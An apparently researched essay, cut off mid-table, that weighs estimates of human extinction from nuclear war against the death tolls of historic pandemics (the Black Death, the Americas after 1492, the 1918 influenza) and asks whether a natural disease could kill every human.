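The most detailed forecasts over a set period come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, made forecasts, argued about them and revised them. The tournament defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000.

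The institute compared the results with earlier estimates. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed researchers at a conference in 2008, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong published a report on global risks in 2015, and the philosopher Toby Ord gave his own odds in *The Precipice* (2020). Michael Aird's 2021 figure is an extrapolation.

| Source | Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Public survey for the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 2% |
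| Aird, 2021 | Nuclear war's contribution to existential risk by 2100 | 1.58% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 1% |
| Tournament: experts on existential risk | Extinction by 2100 | 0.7% |
| Tournament: nuclear experts | Extinction by 2100 | 0.55% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 0.1% |
| Tournament: superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.074% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | "Infinite impact" by 2115 | 0.005% |

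The highest figure is 400 times the lowest, although the outcomes differ. Ord's existential catastrophe and Pamlin and Armstrong's "infinite impact" include a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, so their odds of extinction alone must be lower still. Ord meant his figure only as a rough order of magnitude. He later raised it because of the war in Ukraine, according to the Oman Observer's *Will we survive the next 100 years?*

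The tournament's figures slightly overstate the odds of literal extinction because they include cases where fewer than 5,000 people survive, and a few thousand people living together could probably continue the species.

### From one kind to the other

The tournament also asked about the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, in which nuclear weapons kill more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The superforecasters put this at 4 percent by 2100 and the nuclear experts at 8 percent. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives a rough chance of extinction if a catastrophe happens:

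- superforecasters: 0.074% / 4% = 1.9%, or about 1 in 54
- nuclear experts: 0.55% / 8% = 6.9%, or about 1 in 15

The experts' odds of extinction are about 7.4 times the superforecasters'. The experts put the odds of a catastrophe 2 times as high, and the odds that a catastrophe would lead to extinction 3.7 times as high. The institute likewise suspects that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Some participants expected even a war between India and Pakistan to cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would.

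The calculation has some weaknesses. It divides one median forecast by another, which does not necessarily give what a typical participant believed. Only 13 nuclear experts answered. A war smaller than a full-scale exchange could also count as a catastrophe. By Xia's estimates, a war between India and Pakistan with 16 Tg of soot could kill more than 10 percent of humanity, so the odds of extinction after a full-scale exchange might be higher than calculated.

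Oddly, the result also depends on the date. For a catastrophe by 2030, the same division gives the superforecasters only 0.2 percent and the experts 2 percent. Perhaps they expected later wars to be worse, or thought that a dying population would take decades to fall below 5,000. But the superforecasters expected the number of warheads to grow from 12,700 in 2024 to just 13,500 in 2040, so larger arsenals could explain much of the change only if most of the growth came after 2040. The results may instead differ because people find it hard to distinguish between very small probabilities.

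In Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, the median estimates were a 10 percent chance that nuclear wars would kill at least a billion people by 2100 and a 1 percent chance that they would cause extinction. These estimates imply that if nuclear wars did kill at least a billion people, the chance of extinction would be about one in ten.

| Source | If this happens | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Oman, 2012 | A war with 150 Tg of soot | 0.001 to 0.01% |
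| Ladish | A full-scale exchange | Below 1% |
| Superforecasters, calculated | Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity | 1.9% |
| Nuclear experts, calculated | Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity | 6.9% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, calculated | Nuclear wars kill at least a billion people | 10% |

People who directly estimated the chance of extinction by nuclear war gave much lower figures than those calculated from the tournament and the survey. Oman and Ladish each considered a specific war and where people might survive it. Most people in the tournament and the survey had to consider many risks at once, and they could easily write down 0.5 percent for something that seems very unlikely without checking what that figure implies. The lower figures fit the evidence on food and refuges better, though that evidence is not strong enough to justify a figure as low as 1 in 100,000.

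Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side much changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, so track records don't settle the disagreement either. Those questions were about ordinary events over a few years, which makes them weak evidence about anyone's skill at forecasting extinction.

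### Recent warnings

In their 2025 review, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. They give no odds for nuclear extinction.

In October 2026, Brian Toon gave a more alarming estimate in the abstract of his lecture at CISAC. He wrote that explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. Environmental changes and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many again, "approaching the population of the planet". That figure is the upper end of a range that starts at zero, and Toon called these later deaths difficult to predict. Even if 95 percent of people died, 400 million would remain. Toon is also a co-author of Xia's famine study, in which more than a billion people still have food two years after the largest war.

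The same month, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* named nuclear war, with the famine that would follow, as one of two threats that could end humanity by 2100. The other was the malicious use of AI. The commission meant extinction. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, quotes its term "extinction potential" and adds that it considered the probability low. Benton (2026), in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, used the phrase "end humanity as we know it", which might mean only a collapse of civilisation.

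Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, says the commission defines extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Cribb's account needs some care, because it credits the commission with a passage that appears word for word in ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins's abstract. But this definition does match the one from the 2022 tournament, which makes sense because Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces the commission's extinction odds to that tournament. The commission's warning is therefore not independent evidence that the risk is higher than forecasters thought.

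Cribb also reports that the commission counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. These are good reasons to worry about a war starting, but they are not evidence of whether anyone would survive one.

### What the estimates could have missed

All of these odds depend on how well people understand a war that has never happened, and that understanding has been slow to develop. Nuclear weapons had existed for 37 years before Crutzen and Birks drew attention to smoke, which now looks like the deadliest effect. Toon notes that scientists have still written only tens of papers on what a nuclear war might do to humanity, compared with thousands on the extinction of the dinosaurs.

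In 2010 Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg explained how to allow for mistakes of this kind. An argument that a disaster is very unlikely might itself be wrong, so the full probability has two parts:

P(extinction) = P(sound) × P(extinction if sound) + P(flawed) × P(extinction if flawed)

Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 if Oman's reasoning is sound and 10 percent if it contains a serious flaw. With a 5 percent chance of such a flaw, the total would be 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.5 percent, nearly all of it from the possible flaw. With a 1 percent chance of a flaw, the total would still be about 0.1 percent, ten times Oman's higher figure.

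The inputs are guesses, but the example shows why nobody should be very confident in odds as low as 1 in 100,000. Such odds could also be too high, since modern cities might not produce firestorms. But these errors don't cancel out, because a mild nuclear winter would only make a very small chance of extinction smaller, while a much worse one than expected, or some effect of war that nobody has noticed, could make it many times larger.

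This kind of uncertainty raises the risk of extinction and is the best reason not to call the risk zero. But it does not make extinction likely, because an unknown effect would have to kill people in places as different as Tasmania, the high Andes and the islands of Vanuatu before they could adapt.

The uncertainty is greater for the arsenals of the 1980s. Oman considered 150 Tg of soot, but a war in 1986 might have produced two or three times as much. Ladish says many more warheads could make extinction more likely. If the chance after a full-scale exchange today is a few tenths of a percent, it could have been a few percent in 1986, though no study supports a precise figure.

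### Several disasters at once

In a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, the political scientist Nick Ritchie argues that even a limited nuclear exchange could cause failures far from the explosions. The organisation's summary, *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, describes food prices soaring and water and power systems collapsing just when people most need their governments. These failures happen because modern systems depend closely on one another and have little spare capacity.

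Failures of this kind could greatly increase the number of deaths but would do much less harm to smallholders who depend little on trade or the state. The failures therefore raise the risk of a global catastrophe more than the risk of extinction.

Biological weapons could be a greater danger to isolated survivors. The Soviet Union developed them on a large scale during the Cold War, and a government that had launched its nuclear missiles might use them too. An infection could reach places that no missile would hit, although the war would stop most of the travel that spreads disease. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins take combinations of disasters seriously and point out that several past mass extinctions probably had more than one cause, but they still consider human extinction "a very high bar" for several threats together.

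### Collapse and a later blow

Survivors might also fail to rebuild, and then die in a later disaster that a richer society could have prevented. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give the example of an asteroid that a world recovering from nuclear war would lack the resources to divert. Such an asteroid is very unlikely to arrive during the recovery. They cite an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide will hit the Earth in the coming century, and many people might survive the impact.

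Natural disasters would add little to the risk of extinction unless the collapse lasted a very long time. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the survival of humans and their close relatives to estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending the species in any one year. At that rate, the risk would be at most about 0.1 percent over 1,000 years and 1.1 percent over 10,000. Most early humans had no farms, medicine or governments, so their record is a fairly good guide for people who had lost them. The estimate would be too optimistic for a single group of a few thousand, which one local disaster could destroy.

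To lead to extinction, then, a collapse would usually have to last thousands of years or leave very few people alive. Survivors who rebuilt could reinvent nuclear weapons and fight another war. But counting all of that later danger as a result of the first war would be strange, since a world that avoided the war would also face danger from its own weapons.

A permanent collapse of civilization would also be an existential catastrophe, and it could well be more likely than extinction because a war could cause it without reaching every refuge. Nobody knows how likely it is that survivors would never rebuild. They would have books, scrap metal and the knowledge that an industrial society was possible, but much of the most accessible coal and oil would already be gone. Someone could therefore agree with Ladish that a nuclear war would almost certainly leave survivors and still think Ord's 0.1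 percent is too low.

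## How deadly were the worst pandemics on record?

Epidemics have killed a larger share of some populations than planners ever expected a nuclear war to kill. The worst official estimate for the United States was that a nuclear war would kill 77 percent of the population, while the population of the Americas fell by about 90 percent in the century after Columbus arrived in 1492. The Black Death killed between a quarter and two-thirds of Europeans in about five years. The influenza of 1918 killed a much smaller share of people but spread to almost the whole world. All these figures are rough because few places counted their dead, so researchers work from tax lists, death duties, pollen and DNA.

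### The Black Death in Europe

Plague is a bacterial disease of wild rodents that fleas can carry to people. It reached Mediterranean ports in 1347, probably on ships bringing grain from the Black Sea, and had spread across most of Europe by 1352. Nineteenth-century historians relied on chronicles, which rarely contain usable numbers, and thought that at least a quarter of Europeans had died. The traditional figure later became a third, which would be about 27 million of Europe's roughly 80 million people.

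The Norwegian historian Ole Benedictow thinks this is far too low. He combined about 190 local studies and estimated that 60 percent of Europeans died. In *How Many People Died in the Black Death?* (2023), a chapter from the revised edition of his book, he draws on about 300 studies and calls 60 percent cautious. Zimmer (2022), in the New York Times, gives Benedictow's new figure as 65 percent, which would be about 52 million people.

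Extra studies help less if they cover the same few kinds of place. Benedictow himself writes that only England has records good enough to estimate a national death rate, and only for its countryside. Noymer (2007), in *Contesting the Cause and Severity of the Black Death*, objects that Benedictow is most critical of the sources that show few deaths. For example, records from Mallorca point to a death rate of 16 percent, but Benedictow set them aside, partly because nobody had explained why the rate was so low. Noymer sees nothing strange in an epidemic that varies from place to place.

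The fatality rate of plague also limits how many people could have died. Untreated plague kills 50 to 60 percent of patients in modern populations. At that rate, 60 percent of Europeans could have died only if nearly everyone had caught it. Benedictow assumes that medieval plague killed 80 percent of the people it infected, so three-quarters of the population must have caught it (0.60 / 0.80). Noymer finds this possible, since people were badly fed and lived close together, but doubts that the Black Death killed more than half of Europe.

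### How tax and manorial records mislead

Medieval tax records usually counted hearths, or households. If plague killed four people in a family of five, the household would still be on the next list, and comparing the two lists would miss all four deaths. Roosen and Curtis (2018), in *The ‘light touch’ of the Black Death in the Southern Netherlands*, add that the lists may have left out poor households and were often many years apart. Two Flemish villages with unusually well-timed counts lost 25 and 18 percent of their households between 1347 and 1351, so they may have lost a larger share of their people. But hearth counts can also exaggerate deaths, because some families moved away.

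Manorial records, which landlords kept, have a different gap. When a tenant died, the family owed the lord a death duty, often its best animal, and a clerk wrote it down. The clerk had no reason to record the death of a wife, child or labourer. PBS Wisconsin's *Lucy Worsley Investigates the Black Death* shows an English roll that lists 103 dead heads of families. The programme assumes that the people the clerk ignored made up about 80 percent of the village, and arrives at nearly 600 deaths, or half the population. (Multiplying 103 by five gives only 515.)

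That method works only if women, children and younger men died at the same rate as the heads of families. If they died at half that rate, about 310 people would have died, between a quarter and a third of the village. A list from another English manor, Warboys, names tenants who fell ill in 1349 and recovered. It includes 19 men and only three women, probably because men held most of the land (*Medieval records reveal how long Black Death survivors needed to recover*, 2026).

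An epidemic can be almost invisible in town records. In Douai, now in northern France, a third of the aldermen died during the years of the Black Death, as did six of the nine vicars at one church. Yet hardly any wills survive from those years, and some historians concluded that the plague had largely missed the town. Roosen and Curtis think the wills are missing because normal record-keeping had broken down. Towns also refilled with people from the countryside, so a count taken a few years later could look almost normal.

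### What pollen can add

Pollen provides a check on the plague's death toll that doesn't depend on written records. It settles in lakes and bogs, where it can survive for centuries. A farming district that lost half its workers would have grown less grain, and scrub would have spread over the abandoned fields. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity*, compared 1,634 pollen samples from 261 sites for the centuries before and after the plague. They first tested the method on Sweden and Poland, where papal tax payments provide a separate record of population. Both the pollen and the tax records indicated that Sweden's population had fallen and Poland's had grown.

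Seven of the 21 regions in the study suffered a catastrophic change, according to Zimmer. Farming shrank sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy, but held steady or grew in Ireland, much of Spain and most of central and eastern Europe. Izdebski and colleagues conclude that historians should not apply death rates from well-documented places to the rest of the continent. Many of those rates come from towns, where crowding may have made plague worse, but 75 to 95 percent of people in every region lived in the countryside.

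Pollen can also mislead, because it doesn't measure population directly. Samples from the same site are 58 years apart on average, so a short crash may not show up. The historian John Aberth, who still thinks about half of Europeans died, suggested to Zimmer that immigrants could have taken over empty farms. Izdebski replied that if half the population had died everywhere, so many immigrants would have had nowhere to come from.

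Where grain pollen did fall, the Black Death may not have been the only cause. Curtis (2022) argues in *Reduction in grain pollen indicates population decline* that such a fall indicates a smaller population, but not necessarily deaths in the Black Death. Later plagues could have contributed. One in 1361 killed perhaps 10 to 30 percent of people in the places it struck in England, according to *Selective mortality during famine and plague events in medieval London*. However, Izdebski's group found much the same pattern when they compared only the 25 years on either side of the Black Death. They had too few sites to include the Low Countries or central and northern England, which historians have studied closely.

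Europe's overall death rate could have been much lower than the rate in its worst-hit regions. If, hypothetically, seven regions lost 60 percent of their people and fourteen others of the same size lost 20 percent, the overall loss would be 33 percent. The most likely total for Europe is between a third and a half, which is also the range given in the University of York's *The Black Death’s counterintuitive effect* (2026). The same page puts the death rate in some cities as high as 80 percent.

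The worldwide toll is even less certain. *The Natural and Clinical History of Plague* cites estimates of 25 million and more than 50 million deaths in Europe. If the world then had about 440 million people, those deaths were roughly 6 to 12 percent of humanity. Estimates of 75 to 200 million deaths worldwide are common, but historians have only begun to study the plague's effects in much of Asia and Africa. The pandemic never reached the Americas or Australia, and it didn't reach Iceland until the early fifteenth century.

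### The Americas after 1492

The oceans kept the Black Death out of the Americas, but this isolation also left the people there with no immunity to smallpox, measles and other diseases from Europe and Africa. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the Indigenous population of the Americas fell by 90 percent, from 60.5 million in 1492 to about 6 million in 1600.

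The starting population is very uncertain, because the first colonial censuses came after the first epidemics. Researchers have to estimate it from the size of armies, tribute payments, the remains of houses and how much food the land could produce. For the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, estimates based on the same eyewitness report range from 60,000 to 8 million people.

Koch and colleagues gathered 119 published regional estimates, added them in every possible combination and took the middle result. Half of the combinations gave totals between 44.8 and 78.2 million. The team did not judge which estimates were better, so this range mainly shows how far scholars disagree. If most of the estimates contain the same error, the middle result would too. Other totals for the hemisphere include an often-quoted 40 million and a high estimate of 112 million, and some scholars in the early and mid-twentieth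 century gave far lower figures.

This uncertainty affects the number of people lost much more than the percentage. The table assumes that 6 million people remained in 1600.

| Population in 1492 | People lost by 1600 | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 34 million | 85% |
| 60.5 million | 54.5 million | 90% |
| 112 million | 106 million | 95% |

The later population is also uncertain, with estimates for the years between 1600 and 1700 ranging from 4.5 to 14.4 million. The highest estimate would make the decline from 60.5 million smaller, at 76 percent.

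Many accounts say that 56 million people died. That number comes from the highlights published with the paper, which New Savanna's *The origins of the Anthropcene and of the modern world* (2019) reproduces. The paper's main text gives 54.5 million. Both figures are the difference between the populations in 1492 and 1600, not a count of deaths, since almost everyone alive in 1492 would have died by 1600 anyway.

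The World's *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* describes that death toll as the largest in history relative to world population. That is doubtful, because the Black Death may have killed as large a share of humanity in about five years.

### How epidemics became a collapse

The American decline took a century and many diseases. Koch and colleagues list these epidemics among others, all in populations with little or no immunity:

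| Place and date | Disease | Share killed |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1520 | Smallpox | 30 to 50% |
| Mexico, 1545–1548 | Cocoliztli, a disease of uncertain cause | 80% |
| Inca lands, 1585–1591 | Smallpox and measles | 30 to 60% |
| Iceland, 1707–1709 | Smallpox | 20 to 25% |
| Northwestern United States, 1830–1840 | Malaria | 87% |

By one count, at least eight major diseases struck the Americas. If each killed 30 percent of the people who had survived the earlier ones, about 6 percent of the original population would remain (0.7^8).

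That calculation leaves out births. If the eight epidemics came at equal intervals between 1492 and 1600, and the population grew by 1 percent a year between them, about 17 percent of the original population would remain, nearly three times as many as without that growth. Anything that kept the survivors from raising children therefore made the final decline much worse.

Conquest did this in several ways. Colonists killed people in wars, enslaved them and forced them off their land. Crops failed because too few healthy people were left to work the fields, and the sick often had nobody to nurse them. Hunger and social upheaval also reduced births. *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives* likewise lists enslavement, warfare, displacement and the loss of food sources as causes alongside disease.

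Koch and colleagues find no evidence that limited genetic diversity among Native Americans' small group of ancestors made the diseases deadlier, although some researchers have suggested that it left Native Americans more vulnerable. They still consider epidemics the main cause of the population decline, but nobody can divide the deaths precisely among the causes. According to *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas*, it is still largely unknown which infections were responsible and how much each contributed.

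Losses also varied by place. Coastal Peru lost about 10 percent of its people at first, while central Mexico may have lost 87 percent within fifty years. In the Caribbean, about 22,000 Indigenous people remained by 1570. If the starting population was 4 million, that would be a decline of more than 99 percent. Most estimates put the starting population at 300,000 to 500,000, which would make the decline 93 to 96 percent.

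Pollen records from the Americas are as patchy as those from Europe. Koch and colleagues discuss 14 farmed sites in Central and South America. The vegetation changed at seven, which researchers attribute to depopulation after Europeans arrived. People had abandoned another three before 1492, and they used the land at the remaining four more intensively after that date. *Non-uniform tropical forest responses to the ‘Columbian Exchange’* also warns against assuming that forests changed in the same way everywhere.

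### Why genetic estimates are lower

Several genetic studies suggest a smaller decline. After a population crashes, its later members are more closely related, just as two people from a very small village probably share a recent ancestor (National Geographic, 2011). Science News' *DNA highlights Native American die-off* reports that Brendan O'Fallon and Lars Fehren-Schmitz used such evidence to estimate that Native American numbers fell by about 50 percent and recovered within 200 to 300 years.

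Other results differ widely. *A time transect of exomes from a Native American population* estimates a 57 percent fall in the effective population size of one people on the Northwest Coast. In *The Legacy of Infectious Disease Exposure on the Genomic Diversity*, DNA from 33 people in Mexico suggests a fall from 94,100 to 4,800, or 95 percent, though the peak came centuries before Columbus and the margins of error are wide. *Reconstructing Native American Migrations from Whole-Genome and Whole-Exome Data* could not detect the crash, despite strong historical evidence for it.

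These methods estimate effective population size, which may not fall in proportion to the actual number of people. A short population crash also removes little genetic variation. By the formula given earlier, a population reduced to an effective size of 1,000 for a century, or about four generations, would lose only 0.2 percent of its variation.

Living people also descend only from survivors, so their DNA contains little trace of groups that died out. The Christian Science Monitor's *DNA research suggests large-scale collapse of Native American ancestors* reports that one team found no matches between the maternal lineages of 92 ancient people and those of modern Native Americans. For these reasons, a genetic estimate of a 50 percent population decline is only weak evidence against a 90 percent decline.

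### The influenza of 1918

The 1918 influenza spread around the world much faster than either of the earlier disasters. Most of its victims died during a four-month period in the autumn of 1918. Humphreys (2018) writes in *The influenza of 1918* that it infected nearly everyone and made a third of the world's people ill.

Even so, estimates of the death toll differ almost sixfold. *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza* traces the figure from 21.5 million in the 1920s to between 24.7 and 39.3 million in 1991. In 2002 Niall Johnson and Juergen Mueller added up estimates for individual countries and got about 50 million. They thought the true number could be twice as high, because so many deaths went unrecorded.

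In 2018, Peter Spreeuwenberg and colleagues estimated that the 1918 flu killed only about 17 million people. They used yearly deaths from all causes in 13 countries with good records, plus data from British India, to calculate how many more people had died than expected, allowing for the war. They then extended the result to the rest of the world. The world had about 1.8 billion people in 1918, so the full range of estimates, 17 to 100 million deaths, is about 1 to 5.6 percent of humanity.

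Johnson and Mueller relied on local estimates of very uneven quality, and Spreeuwenberg's group had to assume that a few countries could represent places with almost no records, including most of Africa and China.

Estimates of Japan's death toll in the 1918–19 influenza pandemic depend heavily on the method used. Those based on death registers run from 257,000 to 481,000, or less than 1 percent of the population. Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, used population counts for each prefecture instead and found a loss of about 2 million people, or 3.6 to 3.7 percent. A population loss can include births that never happened, so the number of deaths may lie between the register estimates and Chandra's figure.

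Death rates also varied widely between countries. *The 1918 influenza pandemic in Montevideo* gives about 0.2 percent for Denmark, 4.0 to 5.8 percent for Kenya and up to 8 percent for one Indian province, though researchers used different methods in different places.

The worst losses were in small, remote communities. In November 1918 a steamer from New Zealand brought influenza to Western Samoa, where it killed about 8,500 people, more than a fifth of the population. American Samoa, about 130 kilometres away, kept out ships and had no deaths. At Okak, an Inuit settlement in Labrador, about 200 of some 260 people died. In the Alaskan village of Brevig Mission, influenza killed 72 of about 80 adults in five days.

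In these places almost everyone fell ill at once. In the northern villages, few people were well enough to fetch food or keep fires going as winter set in, so hunger and cold killed some who might have survived the infection.

### High death rates and wide spread

| | World | Region | Worst-hit communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1347–1352 | 6 to 12%, counting only deaths in Europe | 25 to 65% of Europeans | Up to 80% in some cities |
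| Americas, 1492–1600 | About 10%, over a century | About 90% (published estimates: 40 to 95%) | More than 90% in the Caribbean; some peoples disappeared |
| Influenza, 1918–1919 | 1 to 5.6% | About 0.2% in Denmark to 5.8% in Kenya | About 77% at Okak; 90% of adults at Brevig Mission |

Death rates were highest in the smallest populations, partly for statistical reasons. Among thousands of villages, a few will have very high death rates by chance, and historians remember those, while the figure for a continent averages the worst places with the mildest. But the communities that lost most of their people also shared conditions that have never applied to the whole species at once: they had little or no immunity, nearly everyone fell ill together, and there was hardly anyone to care for the sick.

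Influenza reached more of humanity than the other diseases but killed only a few percent. Plague and the American epidemics killed much larger shares of the people they reached, but much of the world was not exposed to them or already had some immunity. An extinction-level disease would need both influenza's reach and a higher death rate than plague or the American epidemics.

### Who recovered

Europe recovered slowly because plague kept coming back. In Hainaut, a county in what is now Belgium and northern France, the count collected more death duties in the plague years of 1360 and 1401 than during the Black Death, according to Roosen and Curtis. The surviving records begin only in June 1349, so they probably miss some earlier deaths. The population returned to its old level in the sixteenth century in Italy, Spain and Portugal, but not until the eighteenth in parts of England. The survivors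 kept their land, languages and institutions, and many earned higher wages, as Hirshleifer's work on recovery showed.

Native Americans often had no such chance, because colonists took the land and controlled the labour of those who remained. Some peoples nearly disappeared. The Xinguano of the Brazilian Amazon once lived in many towns, but a survey in the 1950s found only about 500 people. At Okak, the survivors moved to other settlements.

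Other peoples did disappear as distinct groups, but their family lines did not always end. In *Reconstructed Lost Native American Populations from Eastern Brazil*, researchers reconstructed the ancestry of vanished peoples from DNA segments in living Brazilians with mixed ancestry. These peoples had effective population sizes similar to those of Native American groups that survive today.

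## Could a natural disease kill every human?

No known disease both spreads to almost everyone and kills almost everyone it infects. Measles can come close to spreading that widely but kills few of the people it infects. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, but people almost never pass it to each other. Several things make it unlikely that one natural disease would do both, but none makes it impossible, and disease has helped wipe out some animal species.

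### Why some people escape infection

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. As an epidemic goes on, infected people increasingly meet people who have already had the disease, so each case leads to fewer new ones. When the average falls below one, the epidemic shrinks, and some people never catch the disease. The final-size equation gives their share:

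1 − z = exp(−R0 × z)

Here z is the share of the population that ever catches the disease. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* derives the equation as follows. Each infected person passes the germ to R0 people on average, including some who have already had it, so the average person receives it R0 × z times. If this happens at random, the chance of never receiving it is exp(−R0 × z), which must equal the share who escape, 1 − z.

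With an R0 of 3, about 94 percent of people are infected and 6 percent escape infection. If the disease kills 90 percent of those it infects, about 85 percent of the population dies. The surviving 15 percent would be about 1.2 billion of the people alive today.

| R0 | Share who escape infection | People who escape, out of 8 billion | Share alive if 90% of the infected die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.6 billion | 28% |
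| 3 | 6% | 480 million | 15% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 56 million | 11% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 360,000 | 10% |
| 15 | 0.00003% | 2,400 | 10% |

The R0 in the last row is close to that of measles, which is usually estimated at 12 to 18. If a disease that infectious killed everyone who caught it, the equation implies that only about 2,400 people would survive, scattered around the world. The equation alone is therefore not very reassuring.

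### What happens when the infected die

For a very deadly disease, even those figures may be too optimistic. In an ordinary epidemic, people who have recovered slow the spread because contact with them causes no new infections. The dead do not slow it in this way, so the equation works for a deadly disease only if the people still alive meet fewer others as the population shrinks, which ecologists call density-dependent transmission.

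If the survivors keep meeting as many people as before, the share who escape is instead:

1 − z = (1 − d × z)^(R0/d)

Here d is the share of infected people who die. If R0 is 3 and d is 90 percent, almost everyone catches the disease, and 10 percent of the population survives instead of 15. If d is 100 percent, nobody survives, even if R0 is only slightly above 1.

*Times from infection to disease induced death and their influence* proves that a fatal disease cannot wipe out its host population if transmission falls in a certain way with population density, though it can still cause a drastic decline. Boldin and Kisdi (2016) note that extinction is possible if each individual's rate of contact stays constant as the population shrinks.

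Unfortunately, the second case may describe people better. *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling* reports that blood surveys for a range of human infections are roughly consistent with R0 being the same in populations of different sizes. But a town that has always been small is a poor guide to a city that has lost 99 percent of its people, because with schools, shops and transport closed, the survivors would probably meet far fewer people than before.

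### Isolation, resistance and fear

Both equations assume one well-mixed population. But a disease has to reach each island and remote valley before it can spread there, however high its R0. American Samoa, for example, escaped the 1918 influenza by keeping ships out.

People also differ in how easily they catch a disease. If a disease had an R0 of 15 among ordinary people, but one person in ten was only a tenth as likely to catch it at each exposure, about 23 percent of this more resistant group would escape infection. That is about 185 million people, compared with 2,400 if everyone were equally susceptible. Others might catch the disease and survive. Such differences are common. For example, about 1 percent of people of northern European descent have two copies of a gene variant that protects them against most strains of HIV. But it's possible that no one would be resistant to a new disease.

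Changes in behaviour could help even if nobody were resistant to the disease. To stop an epidemic from growing, people have to cut their infectious contacts by 1 − 1/R0, which is two-thirds for an R0 of 3 and 93 percent for an R0 of 15. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) cites modelling that suggests Covid-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries without restrictions. A much deadlier disease would give people a stronger reason to stay apart, but they would have to notice it in time, and HIV spread for decades before doctors recognised it.

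### Do diseases evolve to become mild?

In the early 1980s, Roy Anderson and Robert May developed the trade-off theory of how diseases evolve. Biologists now mostly prefer it to the common argument that diseases become milder over time because a germ that kills its host also loses the place it lives. In the simplest version of the theory, a strain's R0 is the number of people it infects per day multiplied by the number of days its host stays infectious. Faster growth inside the body often increases daily infections but shortens the infectious period by killing the host sooner.

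Suppose a mild strain infects 0.2 people a day for 10 days, a moderately deadly one 0.5 a day for 8 days, and a very deadly one 1 a day for 3 days. Their R0s are 2, 4 and 3. The moderately deadly strain spreads best, so natural selection makes the mild strain's descendants deadlier and the very deadly strain's descendants less deadly.

The best-known example is myxoma, a virus that Australia released in 1950 to control rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99 percent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, the most common strains killed between 70 and 95 percent, because rabbits that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus. This fits the theory well, but a human disease that weakened as much would still be far deadlier than the 1918 influenza.

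The trade-off also weakens or disappears if a germ can spread before its host dies or without the host's help. Untreated HIV kills almost everyone it infects, but only after about ten years, which leaves plenty of time for it to spread. Cholera can spread through water from people too ill to walk. Plague lives mainly in rodents, so killing people has little effect on its survival.

Even where the trade-off theory applies, selection for milder strains takes time. Most deaths in the 1918 pandemic came within four months, and a new disease could cause most of its deaths before a milder strain took over. Selection can also favor a strain that spreads faster even if it eventually destroys the population it depends on, which Boldin and Kisdi call evolutionary suicide. The theory helps explain why many old diseases are less deadly than they might be, but it doesn't guarantee that the same will be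 true of a new disease.

### Animals that disease has wiped out

In *Mechanisms of disease-induced extinction* (2005), the ecologists de Castro and Bolker compared mathematical models with cases from nature. In the simplest models, a germ that infects only one species dies out before that species does. The two causes of extinction cited most often in field studies were a small population before the epidemic and a reservoir, meaning another species or a place where the germ can persist. The third main cause is transmission that does not slow as the population thins, as in many sexually transmitted infections.

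Two native rat species on Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, met these conditions. Black rats arrived in 1899, and both native species had apparently died out within a decade. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) describes later tests on museum specimens of the native rats. Researchers found DNA from a blood parasite common in black rats, but only in specimens collected after the black rats arrived. People on the island had also reported seeing many sick rats. The evidence that the parasite wiped out the native rats is strong but not conclusive, because nobody can now test how deadly it was to them.

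The worst known wildlife disease is a fungus that attacks the skin of frogs and other amphibians. It came from the Korean peninsula, and the amphibian trade spread it around the world. McCallum and colleagues attribute more than 70 extinctions and the decline of about 500 other species to it. Tadpoles and tolerant frog species carry the fungus without dying, and it also spreads through water, so a vulnerable species can keep catching it even when few individuals remain.

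| Condition | Christmas Island rats | Amphibians and the skin fungus | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small population beforehand | Yes, confined to one island | Some species | No |
| Reservoir | Black rats | Tadpoles, tolerant frogs and water | For some diseases |
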